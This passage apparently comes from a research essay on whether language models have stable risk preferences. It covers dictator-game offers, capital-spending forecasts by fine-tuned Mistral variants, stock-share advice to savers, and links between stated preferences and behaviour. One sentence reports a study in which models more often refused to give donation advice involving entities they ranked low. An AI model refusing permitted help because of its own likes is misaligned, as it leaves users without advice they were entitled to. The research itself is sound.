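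### Whose money and whose role

Changing who owns the money can also change the role the model plays. Mikaelson and colleagues found that some models were more careful with gambles for a person than for themselves. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, reports a larger effect, but for sharing rather than risk.

Cook and colleagues used a version of the dictator game. The model, as Player A, decides how much of a pot of money to offer Player B. If B rejects the offer, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. One prompt asked the model to advise Player A, another addressed the model directly as a player, and a third described the game from outside and then told the model to take A's role. The table shows the estimated share offered to B when the prompt did not ask for reasons.

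| Model | Advises Player A | Addressed as a player | Told to take A's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |

Scout advises others to be selfish but offers nearly half when it is the player. For three of the five models, results also differ greatly between the two ways of making a model the player. If role matters this much in the allocation task, one score cannot describe both how a model invests and how it advises.

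The models' explanations also support the recalled-advice reading. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing findings that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Those findings concern the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if B refuses. In the dictator game, A loses nothing if B refuses, so the model had recalled advice for the wrong game. Describing the task as a currency exchange instead of a division of money made the models more selfish, although the trade-off was the same.

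The source of the money can also matter. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose a premium product 36% more often when they paid with a gift card than when they paid from a checking account. The allocation prompt describes the $100 as "an initial endowment", which sounds more like a gift than savings. Nobody has tested whether models would invest less if the prompt described the money as savings.

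Some evidence suggests that models can play a typical person well. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans choose between pairs of life stories. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. We would expect this from a model that gives the majority's answer. If 70% of people prefer one life, the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen person's choice 70% of the time, but two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

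If a model is playing a typical investor, its choices should also change when the prompt describes the investor. Huang and colleagues told the models that they were a sorter of farm produce, a nurse or a manager of computer systems, jobs with average pay of about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000. Only six of the 28 models raised their bids moderately with income, as the researchers expected people to do. Most changed their bids only slightly or in no consistent order.

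Adding "Imagine you are a human" left 86 of 140 bids unchanged. This result is consistent with a model that already answers as if it were human and with one that ignores the sentence.

### Forecasts of capital spending

If the allocation score reflects a general attitude to risk, it should predict what a model does in other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on forecasts of capital spending, meaning spending on assets such as buildings and equipment. They gave the original Mistral and its four fine-tuned variants transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019 and asked, "How does the firm plan to change its capital spending over the next year?"

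The software split each transcript into pieces of under 2,000 words. An answer of "increase substantially" scored 1, "increase" 0.5, "decrease" −0.5 and "decrease substantially" −1. "No change" and "no information is provided" both scored 0. The mean score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless variant and 0.001 for the combined variant. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that too much alignment makes forecasts overly conservative and could lead firms to invest too little.

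The question is about what the firm plans, so a reader's appetite for risk should not change the answer. The mean score also depends on how often a model reports finding any information about those plans. A mean of 0.124 could come from a model that answers "increase" for a quarter of the pieces and reports no information in the rest, and a mean of 0.001 from one that almost never reports any. A model that systematically predicted cuts would have a negative mean.

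The fine-tuned variants' scores hardly correlated with the original model's. If fine-tuning had only made the model more cautious, its scores would have been lower, but it should still have predicted more spending from the firms that sounded keenest to invest. Fine-tuning evidently changed how the model interpreted the text, which fits the combined variant's loss of ability to recognise sentiment.

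The allocation scores don't predict the forecasts either. The helpful and honest variants put more into the index fund than the original model but forecast less spending. Of the three variants each tuned on a single kind of example, the harmless one invested least and had the highest forecasts.

Ouyang and colleagues offer two further results in support of their interpretation. In a test with 500 transcripts, five fine-tuned models scored near zero whether they answered as an outside investor or as a manager of the firm. The researchers interpret this as a deep change in how the models process risk, but a model that finds no information in the transcripts will also score zero in both roles. The combined variant's scores also predicted spending better when a transcript contained more words such as "honest" and "moral". The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made this language more familiar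 to the model. That explanation concerns how the model reads the transcripts and does not require risk aversion.

The scores add very little to forecasts of what firms later spent. The regressions explain 87.3% of the variation with any version's score, even the combined variant's, which had no statistically reliable effect.

### What models recommend to savers

Financial advice is closer to the allocation task. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to 1,000 people who followed its advice from age 22 to 89. On average, GPT-5.2 recommended holding about 65% in stocks, with a lower share after age 45. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice.

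A 65% share in stocks looks like an allocation score of 6.5, which Merton's formula converts to a gamma of 2.3. Choukhmane and colleagues estimate higher gammas, 5.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Gemini, because their calculation includes the saver's future earnings. Those earnings are steadier than stock prices and so work somewhat like a large holding of bonds. A young person with decades of pay ahead therefore needs a high gamma to want only 65% of her savings in stocks.

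Much of the advice follows rules of thumb. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and the great majority of recommended retirement withdrawals followed the popular rule of withdrawing at most 4% a year. When the researchers replaced the savers' requests with a detailed prompt that set out the person's finances and the expected returns, the share of round saving rates fell to 15%, and only 9% of withdrawals were 4% or less. The estimated gamma fell only from 5.2 to 4.7. The share in stocks therefore changed little under a prompt that removed much of the other conventional advice, which is modest evidence for something like a preference.

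However, an investor with a constant gamma should sell some stocks after prices rise, to return to her chosen share. Under the models' advice, the share drifted upwards almost one for one with prices. Earlier research found that real investors undo about half of such drift. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the models mostly advise on where to put new savings and leave existing holdings alone. If so, the 65% share is not a target that their advice maintains.

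The advice also depends on the user. The recommended share in stocks was 3.5 percentage points lower for requests written by women than for those written by men. To find out why, the researchers randomly added statements such as "I am a man" to requests that did not mention gender. About a third of the gap came from the stated gender, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote.

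GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have no published allocation scores, so it is unknown whether the score predicts the advice models give savers. A researcher could find out by giving twenty or more models both the allocation prompt and a set of savers' requests, then comparing how the models rank on each.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

Studies of other preferences give some idea of how well a score might predict behavior outside the task. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose between every possible pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to. They then tested whether the resulting rankings predicted what the models did in separate conversations.

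The rankings predicted donation advice almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also more often refused to give advice when the choice involved entities they ranked low. The link nearly disappeared when the models had to do other work. In one test, a correct answer to a reading question would win money for one of the entities. Two models did better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking, the researchers found no effect, though with only ten entities per model they could have missed a small effect.

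Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may lead a model to do its best whoever benefits, or the preferences may be learned associations that are too weak to affect its work. Either way, asking a model where to donate is almost the same as asking which organisation it prefers. By analogy, an allocation score might predict how a model advises someone to split savings between stocks and bonds, but not whether it takes risks while writing software.

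Two other studies also found gaps between models' measured preferences and their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the choices of seven models in four areas, such as animals and government policy. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-back choices, but the paper still reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. Among the four outcomes it compared, the mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff, which is the outcome most like an investment return.

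### The case for speaking of preferences

Cook and colleagues estimate language models' preferences, though they write that the models don't actually want anything. They rely on the economic theory of revealed preference, in which a preference is whatever ranking or formula accounts for an agent's choices. The theory requires the choices to be reasonably consistent, but it doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

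On this view, it also doesn't matter where the choices come from. Many people hold 60% of their savings in stocks because they read that they should, and economists still use their portfolios to estimate risk aversion. If a model recalls the same advice and follows it whenever it invests, it has a preference in this sense, even though the preference came from the advice.

The word is also useful if one number can replace a long list of choices. One number can often do this within a single kind of task, as Buchanan and Foster's β did for choices between portfolios. A firm can use β to forecast how a model will choose between two new portfolios, then check whether the forecast was right.

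### The case against

A *risk* preference is a willingness to trade return against uncertainty, so a model that always answers 7, regardless of the fund's return, answers consistently but does not have a risk preference.

Even for a model that responds to returns, gamma is no longer a compact description if each task needs its own value. GPT-4o was less cautious with unnamed portfolios than in the allocation task, and a group of models that included GPT-4o looked risk-loving in Zheng's game. Nobody has found a rule for how gamma changes with the task, so a researcher has to measure the model again in each new setting.

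People's risk-taking also varies with the task and their mood, as defenders can point out, but a change of attitude can't explain some of the models' inconsistent choices. For example, no one should pay more for the limited St. Petersburg game than for the original, however bold or cautious they feel.
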